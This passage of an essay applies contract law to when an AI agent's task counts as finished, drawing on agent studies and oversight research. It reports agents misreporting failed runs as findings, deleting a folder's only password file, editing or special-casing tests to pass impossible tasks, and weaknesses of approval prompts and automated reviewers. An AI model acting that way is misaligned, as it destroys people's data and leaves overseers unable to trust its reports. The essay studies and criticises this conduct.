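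Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also showed them 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with an approval rate of 34% scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader, compared with 35 points before it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests.

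Trivial objections like Kent's to his plumbing probably do not explain most of the gap between the maintainers' judgments of the models' code and the automated grader's. METR tried a more forgiving measure, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores were still only around half of what the automated grader gave them.

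Some changes were rejected because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and those fail on any understanding of the purpose. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Those faults would be trivial in a script that someone will run once, but they are more serious in a library that volunteers have to maintain for years, because being easy to maintain is part of the code's purpose.

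The result is better evidence about tests than about what agents can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advises against using the benchmark at all because of contamination, in which a benchmark's problems or answers get into models' training data. Contamination is a serious problem for ranking models, but it matters less for METR's comparison because the maintainers and the grader judged the same changes.

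Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. Such a test would have rejected Kent's plumbing because the pipe was the wrong brand. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found only one where the grader had rejected a valid solution.

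The research group Epoch AI tried the same kind of comparison on office work that, unlike code, has no tests. It gave models its own staff's tasks and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee, and got one attempt with no human help. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still consider 65% a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions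 but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November, and again none met the employee standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre to the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor, so the same work could be good enough for one purpose but not for another.

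Epoch is a single organisation with a small set of tasks, and its standards may be higher than most. The gap is also narrowing on some tasks. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from its October set because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate on this benchmark has risen from 2.5% at launch to 15.8%.

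### Whether an agent may judge its own substitutions

This evidence supports judging work by its purpose, but it also supports the main objection to the view. If agents often produce work that passes its checks and still isn't acceptable, an agent seems a poor judge of whether its own departures from the task matter. The builders in *Jacob and Youngs* had to persuade a court that their departure was trivial, but an agent that decides for itself that two missing pages are trivial is judging its own work.

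Epoch's results illustrate this worry. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans. Hong and colleagues describe one of the October tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and an agent that mistakes a defect for a result in this way cannot disclose the defect.

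Defenders of the view have a partial answer, which is that it does not require the performer to be the judge. Cardozo left doubtful cases to "the triers of the facts", usually a jury, and denied builders a general licence to substitute for this reason. An agent cannot avoid judgment by sticking to the letter either, since somebody has to decide whether a page that correctly describes last month's menu is "up to date". Outside reviewers are also not perfectly reliable. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted.

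The objection succeeds against silent substitutions. If an agent replaces what the instruction asked for with something it considers equivalent and reports the task as done, the principal loses the chance to disagree, and the evidence suggests that the agent will often be wrong. The objection is much weaker if the agent reports the substitution and its reason, and keeps the original where it can, because someone else can then reject the change. The agent still judges which differences are worth mentioning, so it should report any departure from what the instruction specifies, however small, and use its discretion only for details the instruction leaves open.

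An agent will still not report mistakes it has not noticed in its own work, so under this view, someone or something else must inspect the result when the work matters. Occasional inspection may be enough where a model has a good record on a narrow task, as Claude Fable 5.1 does with Epoch's charts.

### The help pages

Updating the help pages is presumably meant to let customers find correct instructions for the products they use. If the two pages without facts cover rarely used features, the agent has substantially served that purpose with the pages it has corrected. It may stop if it names the two pages and says what is missing. If either page covers something many customers need, such as cancelling a subscription, the task isn't finished, even though the agent has reached the same 95%.

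Before stopping, the agent should fix what it can with reasonable effort. Adding a line at the top of each of the two pages to warn that the details may be out of date takes seconds and keeps customers from relying on wrong information. Sending one email to a colleague who probably knows the facts would also be reasonable, although the agent may lack the authority to take even an easy and useful step.

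The page on the withdrawn product should stay because some customers still own the product, and deleting the page would leave them worse off. The agent could update the page by labeling the product as withdrawn, and mention the label in its report.

The view is weakest when applied to the developer manual. If the purpose is to help customers who read the help pages, the manual is outside the task. But one could equally describe the purpose as giving customers accurate information, which would include the manual if some customers are developers who use it. Almost any purpose can be restated more broadly, and each broader version gives the agent more to do. Cardozo didn't face this difficulty because Kent's builders wanted to do less than the contract required, and nobody proposed work beyond it.

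## The view that the person who set the task decides when it is finished

On this view, a task is finished when the person who set it accepts the work. Until then, the agent has only submitted it. That person knows best what they wanted and bears the consequences of the result. They may also discover what they want only when they see a draft, in which case no specification could have captured it beforehand. If the agent finds several possible purposes for the task, some broader than others, the person can often say in one reply which one they meant.

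Many contracts give one party this power through a satisfaction clause, which makes payment or completion depend on someone's approval of the work. The law has had to deal with approvers who refuse for no good reason and with those who never answer.

### Honest and reasonable dissatisfaction

In *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc.* (1983), Morin, a subcontractor, put up aluminium walls for an extension to a General Motors (GM) plant in Indiana. The contract required a "mill finish" to match the existing walls. The work also needed final approval from the architect or GM's agent, whose decision on "artistic effect" would be final. GM's representative rejected the walls because the finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from an acute angle. Baystone, the main contractor, hired another firm to replace them and refused to pay Morin the remaining $23,000. There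 was evidence that the replacement walls, which GM accepted, were uneven in the same way.

The trial judge told the jury to ask whether a reasonable owner should have been satisfied, and Morin won. Judge Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, upheld the result, relying on section 228 of the Restatement, which prefers the reasonable-person test wherever it is "practicable" to apply it. Otherwise, the approver only has to be honest. A steel plant can't reject pig iron because the manager dislikes its shape, but someone who commissions a portrait on approval wants it to please him, and a jury of connoisseurs shouldn't overrule him.

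Posner saw the reasonable-person test as a guess at what the parties would have agreed if they had foreseen the dispute, not as a protection for the weaker party. A supplier would have charged more if GM could reject its work on a whim, and GM was unlikely to pay extra for control over the look of a factory wall. If GM had wanted a uniform finish, it could have ordered painted siding. But if the contract had clearly let GM reject the work on taste alone, Posner would have enforced it.

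The honesty test can also apply to business decisions. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land for $57,500, subject to an estate agent obtaining shopping-centre leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". The seller backed out, and the trial court held that the developer had promised nothing, since he could always declare himself dissatisfied. The California Supreme Court reversed. Justice Spence thought that a lease involves too many considerations, including the rent, the length and the tenant's finances, for a reasonable-person test. But the developer still had to judge the leases honestly, and he couldn't reject them just because he regretted the purchase.

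An AI agent loses nothing when it is refused, so its principal can fairly reject the work for any honest reason, including a dislike of the tone. The reasonable-person test still helps the agent decide when to submit. The agent can check prices and product names against the company's records without asking anyone, but it is less able to predict a reader's taste, so it should show the principal one rewritten page before it rewrites sixty.

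*Mattei* also helps when a principal keeps asking for more. If the head of support is happy with the corrected pages but now wants a new layout, the agent has finished the original task, and the layout is a new task.

### How carefully people approve agents' work

The simplest way to apply this view to an AI agent is to have a person sign off on the finished work, but sign-off is worth little if the person doesn't check the work. Most of the evidence on this concerns requests to approve single actions, such as running a command, rather than finished work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who are asked for approval too often stop paying close attention to what they approve.

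Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they weren't working on their own projects. But their stakes didn't fall during a session, so low stakes alone don't explain the decline.

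Asking for approval less often would plausibly help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a safeguard that sends a reviewer five hundred requests a day gives worse protection than one that sends five, because the reviewer will approve by habit. However, an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests that fewer requests are not enough.

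Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and a second had a model review the actions. The third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the first group and 14.5 points lower than in the second.

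The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in that group. Because Yan compared whole designs, the experiment can't show which feature caused the problem. It does show that people who write their own rules may still approve actions they never asked for.

People seem to be more critical when asked about the direction of the work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, against 3% of permission prompts. This may be partly because plans leave more to disagree about, but users who reject plans that often are at least not approving them by reflex. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists plan review and warnings about irreversible actions among the methods that go beyond simply approving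 or rejecting.

Even a careful principal may be unable to judge an action they are asked to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), an action may not contain the information needed to judge it, because its effect can depend on other steps. A prompt should therefore describe consequences. "Delete page 41" is much harder to assess than "delete the only page that explains how to repair the withdrawn product".

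There is less evidence about how people review finished work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that projects merged code changes co-written by AI faster than human-only ones, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. That could mean the changes were good or that reviewers looked less closely. METR's results give some reason to suspect the second, since the maintainers in its study were much stricter than the automated grader.

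Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they supervise agents. They found that people adjust their scrutiny to the time available as well as the risk. The researchers warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A user who approves forty edits has not given the agent standing permission to make more.

An agent may also aim for approval instead of quality. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards work that looks good to the rater. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. If an agent's report opens with "all 60 pages are now correct", the person could therefore approve pages they would otherwise have rejected.

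Contract law deals with this by limiting what approval covers. Under article 370 of the Swiss Code of Obligations (droit-bilingue.ch translation), a customer's approval releases the contractor from liability, except for defects that a normal inspection could not have revealed or that the contractor deliberately concealed. It makes sense to limit approval of an agent's work in the same way. Approval should cover only work that the agent has shown its principal, and the agent's report should begin with whatever is missing.

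### The architect's certificate

A principal who can't judge the work can appoint someone who can, such as the architect whose certificate releases a builder's payment. The certificate also gives the builder some protection from an owner who doesn't want to pay. But the architect usually works for the owner and may be careless or dishonest. The Restatement's illustrations, which Open Casebook reprints, mostly vary the facts of one $20,000 repair contract to show when an architect's refusal to certify the work counts. The last row below concerns a $50,000 house instead.

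| What the architect does | Must the owner pay? |
|---|---|
| Explains an honest dissatisfaction that other experts do not share | No |
| Admits to being satisfied but withholds the certificate | Yes |
| Does not inspect properly and gives no reasons | Yes, if the architect ought reasonably to have been satisfied |
| Refuses because of a gross mistake about the facts | Yes, if the architect ought reasonably to have been satisfied |
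| Colludes with the owner to withhold the certificate for work properly done | Yes |

An honest certifier's decision can bind both parties even if it is wrong, because they agreed to rely on that person's judgment. A refusal made without any real judgment falls outside that agreement.

The equivalent for an AI agent is a separate evaluator, either another model or a human expert. An evaluator can do better than a tired user at some jobs. In an Anthropic experiment, an automated reviewer blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. But recognising a destructive command is easier than deciding whether a help page will make sense to a customer. In Liu's test, even a model that read the full record made many mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production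 systems themselves.

The Restatement's concern about inspection applies to the second model behind Claude Code's /goal command. That model cannot open files, so it is like an architect who certifies a roof from the builder's description. An evaluator for the help pages should open the pages and compare them with the product list. Where possible, it should also be a different model from the agent, because two copies of one model can pass bad work without colluding if they misread the same sentence in the same way.

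An agent also shouldn't resubmit unchanged work until it passes. Suppose an evaluator wrongly approves a faulty page one time in five, and its verdicts are independent. If the agent submits the same faulty page five times, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A builder can't avoid an honest architect's refusal by finding a more agreeable architect, and an agent whose work is refused should change it or take the disagreement to its principal.

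If the evaluator crashes or returns nonsense, the agent has no certificate. Yan's permission software sensibly asks the user when its classifier fails or has low confidence, instead of letting the action through.

### When nobody answers

A principal can also leave work open forever by saying nothing. Section 640 of the German Civil Code (English translation from the Federal Ministry of Justice) addresses this. A customer must accept work that conforms to the contract and can't refuse it because of trivial defects. Once the work is complete, the contractor may set a reasonable period for acceptance. The work then counts as accepted unless the customer refuses it within that period and names at least one defect. For consumers, this applies only if the contractor has warned them in writing that silence will count as acceptance.

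When a customer's silence is deemed acceptance, payment falls due, the risk of accidental damage passes to the customer, and the time limit for claims about defects starts to run. That limit is usually two years for repairs to an object and five for a building. The customer can still demand that the contractor fix a defect.

American law has a similar rule for the sale of goods. Under section 2-606 of the Uniform Commercial Code, reproduced in the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-606*, a buyer who has had a reasonable opportunity to inspect goods and fails to reject them has accepted them. Section 2-602, as given in Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-602*, requires the buyer to reject within a reasonable time and to notify the seller. A buyer can also accept goods through conduct. The Nebraska page cites a case in which a buyer mixed a farmer's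 grain with other farmers' grain, which is hard to reconcile with the seller still owning it.

An agent could follow the German procedure closely. It would submit the finished work, show what it had changed and what was missing, and warn in writing that it would treat the job as closed if nobody objected within, say, ten working days. The warning seems worth including for everyone, since most people who use agents won't expect silence to have any effect. Someone on leave has no opportunity to inspect the work, so the agent should try another contact or keep the job open.

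This works because the agent has already done the work, and silence only settles whether it counts as finished. None of these rules lets a contractor treat silence as permission for something new. For example, an owner who ignores a letter asking whether to knock down a wall has not agreed to the demolition.

An agent needs an explicit answer before it takes an irreversible step, because silence may mean that the principal agrees or that they never opened the message. If the agent wrongly assumes agreement and the principal objects later, someone can undo an edit with little delay by restoring the old version, but no one can undo a deletion without a backup.

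In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of a system's passwords. Three of the four deleted the file. Across the full set of tests, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in three more permissive products. The gap appeared even when the underlying model was the same, though the products also differ in other ways.

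Waiting for a reply could also hurt a customer if the page on the withdrawn product contained dangerous instructions. In that case, the agent should look for a step it can undo, such as hiding the page while keeping a copy, and tell its principal at once.

### The help pages

The company didn't say in its instruction who would approve the work, so the agent should treat whoever gave the instruction as the approver unless told otherwise. It should show a short plan and one sample page at the start and ask for a single review at the end, rather than ask for permission 60 times. Judging by Anthropic's testers, an approver asked that often would be paying little attention by the fiftieth page.

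After correcting 57 pages, the agent can stop working, but the task remains open until the company accepts the result. The review request should start with the two pages that are missing facts and ask the approver for those facts or the name of someone who has them. It should also ask whether to keep, label or delete the page on the withdrawn product, and whether the developer manual is part of the job. A person can answer these questions easily, and the agent has no reliable way to answer them itself.

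If the approver has had a fair chance to look and says nothing, the agent may close the job with the 57 corrected pages in place, provided the site keeps the earlier versions. It should record the other three as unresolved. It should not change the manual or delete anything, however long the silence lasts.

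## The view that a task is finished when the effort owed has been spent

Suppose an agent must deliver 60 correct help pages, but two of them need facts that nobody at the company ever recorded. The agent can never finish, however well it works, and withholding approval from the pages won't produce the missing facts. The effort view avoids this by treating some tasks as obligations only to try. The agent has finished such a task when it has tried as hard as it should, whether or not it succeeded.

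Contracts create this kind of obligation through efforts clauses, in which a party promises to try, to a stated or implied standard, but doesn't promise to succeed. These clauses are common where success depends on someone else. Trans-Lex's *Best efforts undertakings*, an entry in a collection of international commercial law rules, gives the example of a party that needs antitrust clearance. The party can prepare a good application, but it can't make the officials approve it.

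### Promising a result and promising to try

The UNIDROIT Principles are model rules for international contracts, and Unilex's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)* reproduces them with official comments. Article 5.1.4 distinguishes a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts. A distributor that promises to sell 15,000 items in a year and sells 13,000 has failed, even if it worked hard. One that promises only its best efforts to expand sales has no number to reach, but it must do what a reasonable business of the same kind would do in the same circumstances, such as advertising and visiting customers. A specialist firm owes more effort than a less sophisticated one.

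People often don't make clear which kind of promise they are making. Article 5.1.5 lists four factors that help to decide, and they give a mixed answer for the help pages:

| Factor | Official illustration | The help pages |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A builder who "will" finish by 31 December promises a result; one who will "try" promises effort | "Bring up to date" sounds like a result |
| Price and other terms | An unusually high price suggests a result | There is no price |
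| Risk | Delivering 20 tons of steel is routine; launching a satellite is not, when 22% of past launches failed | Correcting a page from known facts is routine; finding unrecorded facts is not |
| The other party's influence | A firm teaching a new process can't promise that the customer's engineers will master it | The company controls who answers the agent's questions |

One contract can include both kinds of duty. In an example from the official comments, a firm repairing a machine may owe best efforts on the general quality of the repair but a definite result on replacing certain parts. The same division applies to the help pages. The agent owes effort on the two pages whose facts it lacks, but it owes a result on every page whose facts it has, so having tried doesn't excuse leaving one of those uncorrected.

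The principal also has to co-operate. In one illustration, a collector must apply for permission to export a painting but has no experience with the procedure, which the gallery buying the painting knows well. The gallery should help, even though the contract gives the job to the collector. Similarly, if the head of support knows the missing facts and ignores the agent's question, the company can hardly complain that the agent should have searched longer.

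### How courts measure effort

In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), the New York Court of Appeals had to decide whether a contract required effort that it did not mention. Lady Duff-Gordon, a fashion designer, gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to sell her designs and place her endorsements on other people's products, with the profits to be split equally. She then endorsed some products without him and kept the money. When Wood sued, she argued that they had no contract because he had never promised to do anything.

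Cardozo, writing for a four-to-three majority, found an implied promise to make reasonable efforts. Lady Duff-Gordon had given up the right to sell through anyone else for at least a year, and her only payment was half of whatever Wood earned. Cardozo wrote, "Unless he gave his efforts, she could never get anything." The instruction to the help-pages agent doesn't mention effort either, but an agent that searched one folder and gave up would defeat the point of giving it the job.

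The case doesn't settle how much effort is enough. *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (1979) comes closer. Falstaff had bought the Ballantine beer brands for $4 million plus a royalty of 50 cents a barrel for six years, and had promised its "best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales". It claimed to have lost $22 million on the brands by June 1975. A new owner, Paul Kalmanovitz, then cut Ballantine's advertising from $1 million a year to $115,000 and closed four of Falstaff's six retail distribution centres. Ballantine's sales fell by 30% in 1975 and 46% in 1976, while the sales of all brewers outside the top 15 rose by 2% and then fell by 13%. Falstaff recovered and earned $8.7 million in 1976.

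Judge Friendly, writing for a federal appeals court, held that Falstaff had broken its promise. Falstaff didn't have to "spend itself into bankruptcy", but it couldn't pursue its own profit without fairly considering Ballantine's sales. Treating Ballantine as well as its own brands wasn't enough, because Falstaff was free to let its own brands decline but had promised not to let Ballantine decline.

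Friendly also held that the plaintiff didn't have to identify the steps Falstaff should have taken. Once he had shown that Falstaff didn't care about the volume of sales, Falstaff had to prove that there was nothing significant it could have done without financial disaster. This makes sense because the performer usually knows more about what it tried and what else was possible. An agent that gives up should therefore be able to show its principal a record of its attempts, rather than just report that it couldn't find the information.

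### When the planned route closes

Effort is harder to judge when circumstances change halfway through. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), Justice LeGrow of the Delaware Supreme Court considered whether a buyer still had to pursue a goal after a regulator ruled out the expected way of reaching it.

In 2019, Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a developer of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion up front and up to $2.35 billion more if the business reached ten milestones. Eight of these required clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through the 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The first milestone, worth $400 million, required clearance of Auris's iPlatform robot for one upper and one lower abdominal procedure by the end of 2021. Most of the later regulatory milestones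 covered broader groups of procedures, were worth $150 million each and had deadlines at the end of 2023.

J&J promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the regulatory milestones. The contract defined these as the efforts J&J usually made for its own "priority" devices of similar potential at a similar stage. J&J could consider ten factors, including safety, the difficulty of getting approval and expected profit. But it couldn't act intending to avoid the milestone payments, or base decisions on their cost.

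J&J then made several decisions that slowed the robot's development. It first had iPlatform compete against Verb, a robot from its own joint venture, and the contest took more than 80 Auris employees away from their planned work. iPlatform won, but J&J merged the two projects and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the team, despite its own forecast of a year's delay. J&J also abandoned the plan to get clearance for simple operations first and insisted on starting with a complex gastric bypass.

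In August 2019, the FDA announced that first-generation robots like iPlatform could no longer use 510(k). It later confirmed that iPlatform could use De Novo, a procedure for devices with no equivalent on the market. De Novo review usually takes longer and requires more data, but J&J's analysts expected a delay of only about 60 days, and Auris had built five spare months into the schedule. J&J nevertheless valued the milestones at zero in April 2020, which gave it an accounting gain of about $984 million, and its executives told Auris employees that the milestones had been "canceled". J&J had shelved iPlatform by the end of 2021 and never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

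Fortis, representing Auris's former shareholders, sued and won more than $1 billion at trial. The trial judge held that the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which Delaware law reads into every contract, required J&J to seek De Novo clearance for the first milestone. LeGrow reversed that part. The covenant fills gaps only for developments the parties could not have anticipated, and the FDA had warned Auris before the sale that 510(k) might be unavailable. The parties could have written "510(k) or any successor or alternative pathway" but named only 510(k). J&J therefore didn't have to seek De Novo clearance in place of the 510(k) clearance that the first milestone required.

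J&J argued that the FDA's change excused it from the later milestones too. LeGrow disagreed, because once iPlatform had De Novo clearance for one use, it could serve as the existing device in its own later 510(k) applications. The later milestones were still achievable as written, so J&J still owed its efforts towards them, including seeking De Novo clearance for a first use if the later milestones required it.

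J&J thus owed the De Novo application as a step towards the later milestones, but not as a substitute for the first. A duty to try can require steps that nobody mentioned, but it doesn't change the result the performer must try to achieve.

The ten factors did not excuse J&J's conduct either, because they let it choose among reasonable ways of reaching the milestones but not take steps that would predictably prevent it from reaching them. J&J had not treated Velys, its own orthopaedic robot and the only comparable priority device, this way.

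J&J did better in court over a milestone for Monarch, another Auris robot. The milestone depended on a J&J catheter, and a patient in a study of the catheter had died. J&J spent time trying to persuade the FDA that new trials were unnecessary, but the FDA required them, and J&J missed the deadline. The trial court thought this approach "flawed" in hindsight but commercially reasonable, because J&J had been trying to reach the milestone. Effort can therefore be adequate even when it fails and a better plan was available.

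The trial court had multiplied the value of each missed iPlatform milestone by the parties' own estimate of its chance of success, 75% for the first and 80% for the other five. This gave $300 million for the first and $600 million for the rest, and the appeal removed the $300 million. Fortis's law firm, Selendy Gay (2026), reports a final judgment of about $811 million. In *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, Holmes, Halper and Crough warn that a buyer takes a risk if it stops pursuing milestones because of early setbacks. An agent can make the same mistake by ending a search because one folder is locked.

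The UK Supreme Court also limited a duty to try in *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024). MUR had agreed to carry bauxite for RTI, which was to pay in US dollars. In 2018, the United States imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, and MUR suspended the shipments under a clause about events beyond its control. The clause applied only if MUR couldn't overcome the event by reasonable endeavours. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover the conversion costs. The court held that MUR didn't have to accept, because reasonable endeavours don't include accepting something different from what the contract promised unless the contract clearly provides for it.

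The decision left MUR, which was entitled to dollars, free to choose whether to accept euros, though this may seem overly strict because the euros would have cost it nothing extra. Likewise, if a help page lacks this year's cancellation fee, an agent may offer last year's figure, clearly labelled, but it shouldn't publish that figure as the current fee and count this as a reasonable effort to update the page.

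### When another attempt is worth its cost

The cases give examples of too little effort but no general way to calculate the right amount. Charles Goetz and Robert Scott proposed one in *Principles of Relational Contracts* (1981). They read "best efforts" as the level of effort that produces the greatest combined gain for both parties, as if one business owned both sides of the deal. The performer should continue as long as

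ΔB > ΔC

where ΔB is what the next unit of effort adds to the parties' combined benefit, and ΔC is what it adds to their combined cost.

Suppose Falstaff could sell one more barrel of Ballantine by spending $1.80 on promotion, and the barrel would bring in $2 of profit before promotion and the royalty. After paying the 50-cent royalty, Falstaff would lose 30 cents, so it would prefer not to sell the barrel. But the royalty only moves money from one party to the other, so together they would gain 20 cents. Under Goetz and Scott's rule, Falstaff should therefore make the sale. If the promotion cost $2.10, the parties would together lose 10 cents, and Falstaff could stop. Friendly's test may be more demanding, since it required Falstaff to consider steps that might cause some loss, as long as the loss was not substantial.

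The calculation is simpler for an AI agent because it has no profits to protect. It can compare the benefit to its principal with the principal's costs, including the time of any colleagues it interrupts. Suppose that one of the two unresolved help pages explains how to cancel a subscription and the other describes a rarely used feature. Each unit of work costs $5, and the agent knows what it would add:

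| Unit of work | Benefit added to the cancellation page | Benefit added to the rare-feature page |
|---|---|---|
| First | $40 | $6 |
| Second | $15 | $2 |
| Third | $4 | $1 |

The agent should do two units on the cancellation page and one on the other. This costs $15 and adds $61, for a net gain of $46. Doing all six units would make both pages better, but it would cost $30 and add $68, reducing the net gain to $38.

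An agent doesn't know whether a search will find anything. If V is the value of finding the fact, p is the chance that the next search finds it and c is the value of the resources the search uses, the agent should search as long as p × V > c. After a failed search, the agent should lower its estimate of p, because the failure is evidence that the fact may not be there.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the missing fact is in the company's files. If it is, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. A correct cancellation page is worth $100, a correct rare-feature page $12, and a search still costs $5.

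| Failed searches so far | Chance that the fact is in the files | Chance that the next search finds it | Expected benefit, cancellation page | Expected benefit, rare-feature page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | $30.00 | $3.60 |
| 1 | 43% | 21% | $21.43 | $2.57 |
| 2 | 27% | 14% | $13.64 | $1.64 |
| 3 | 16% | 8% | $7.89 | $0.95 |
| 4 | 9% | 4% | $4.29 | $0.51 |

The agent should make up to four searches for the cancellation page and stop if they all fail, because a fifth would cost $5 for an expected benefit of $4.29. It shouldn't search at all for the rare-feature page. Having already spent $20 is no reason to spend another $5.

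Looking only one step ahead can also make an agent stop too early. De Novo clearance would not have earned Auris's shareholders the first milestone payment, but it would have opened the way to the later ones. Similarly, access to an archive may answer nothing by itself but make the next search much more likely to succeed. The agent should therefore compare whole plans, including plans that use different kinds of step. If a colleague has an 80% chance of knowing the cancellation fee and answering would take $5 of their time, asking has an expected benefit of $80 and should come before any search of the files.

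Stopping the search doesn't end the agent's responsibility for the page. *The Mitigation Principle* (Goetz and Scott, 1983) describes a duty in contract law to make reasonable efforts to minimise losses when events get in the way of a contract's aims. A warning line on the rare-feature page would help limit losses for a few cents.

An agent would struggle to make this calculation alone, because it can estimate the chance that another search will succeed, but the company knows better what a correct page is worth. Kornhauser and Macleod (2005) suggest that best-efforts clauses may instead be badly drafted terms about control. They compare these clauses with the terms in construction contracts that govern changes to the work, and emphasise one party's power to specify the other's obligation after the contract has begun. On that reading, the agent could report that four searches had failed and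 let the company decide whether to pay for more. That seems sensible for expensive decisions, but asking about every $5 search would cost more than the searches.

### Budgets and reports of failure

Budgets and time limits are the easiest way to apply this view to AI agents, but they only limit what an agent may spend and don't show that it has tried properly. An agent with $20 to spend on a page could use up its budget by running the same failed search four times, without making a reasonable effort. Another might learn from its first search that the company never recorded the fact, and be right to stop with $15 left.

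A better instruction would combine a spending limit with minimum steps: "For each missing fact, check the product database and the support archive, then ask the page's last editor once. Spend no more than $20 per page." The parties in *Johnson & Johnson* did something close to this when they defined effort by J&J's usual practice.

The UNIDROIT rules on official permits are a useful model for deciding when to give up. Under article 6.1.14, a party that needs a permit must take the measures necessary to get it but isn't responsible for the outcome. According to the official comment, it has to pursue available appeals only if they have a good chance of success and are reasonable given the value of the deal and the time available. Article 6.1.15 also requires the party to report a refusal promptly where appropriate, and failing to do so is itself a breach. If the authority never decides, article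 6.1.16 generally lets either party end the contract after a reasonable time.

An agent that has emailed a colleague and heard nothing is much like the applicant whose permit is neither granted nor refused. It should wait a reasonable time and then report the page as unresolved. Under the comment on permits, the applicant should also mention whether an appeal is possible. The agent's report should likewise mention any promising step it didn't take, such as searching an archive it couldn't open, so that its principal can decide whether to continue.

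The agent should be just as honest about its chances before it finishes. During the negotiations over Auris, J&J's chief executive said the Monarch milestone was so certain that J&J regarded the $100 million payment as effectively up front. He didn't mention the patient's death or the FDA inspection that followed, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a finding of fraud. An agent that has made four failed searches and says it will "probably find the fee soon" may persuade its principal to pay for work that isn't worth doing.

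Some evidence suggests that agents handle impossible tasks badly when they have no clear way to stop. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that treated the tested cases specially. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in this way on 54% of one set of tasks. When the researchers gave it an explicit option to stop and flag the problem for a human, the rate fell to 9%.

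The size of the drop suggests that some of the cheating came from how the researchers set up the task, though a coding task with contradictory tests differs from a help page with a missing fact, and the models in the experiment date from 2025. A company that accepts only "60 pages corrected" gives its agent a reason to make up the missing facts. It would do better to accept "57 corrected, two searched for and not found, one awaiting a decision" as a proper way to end the job.

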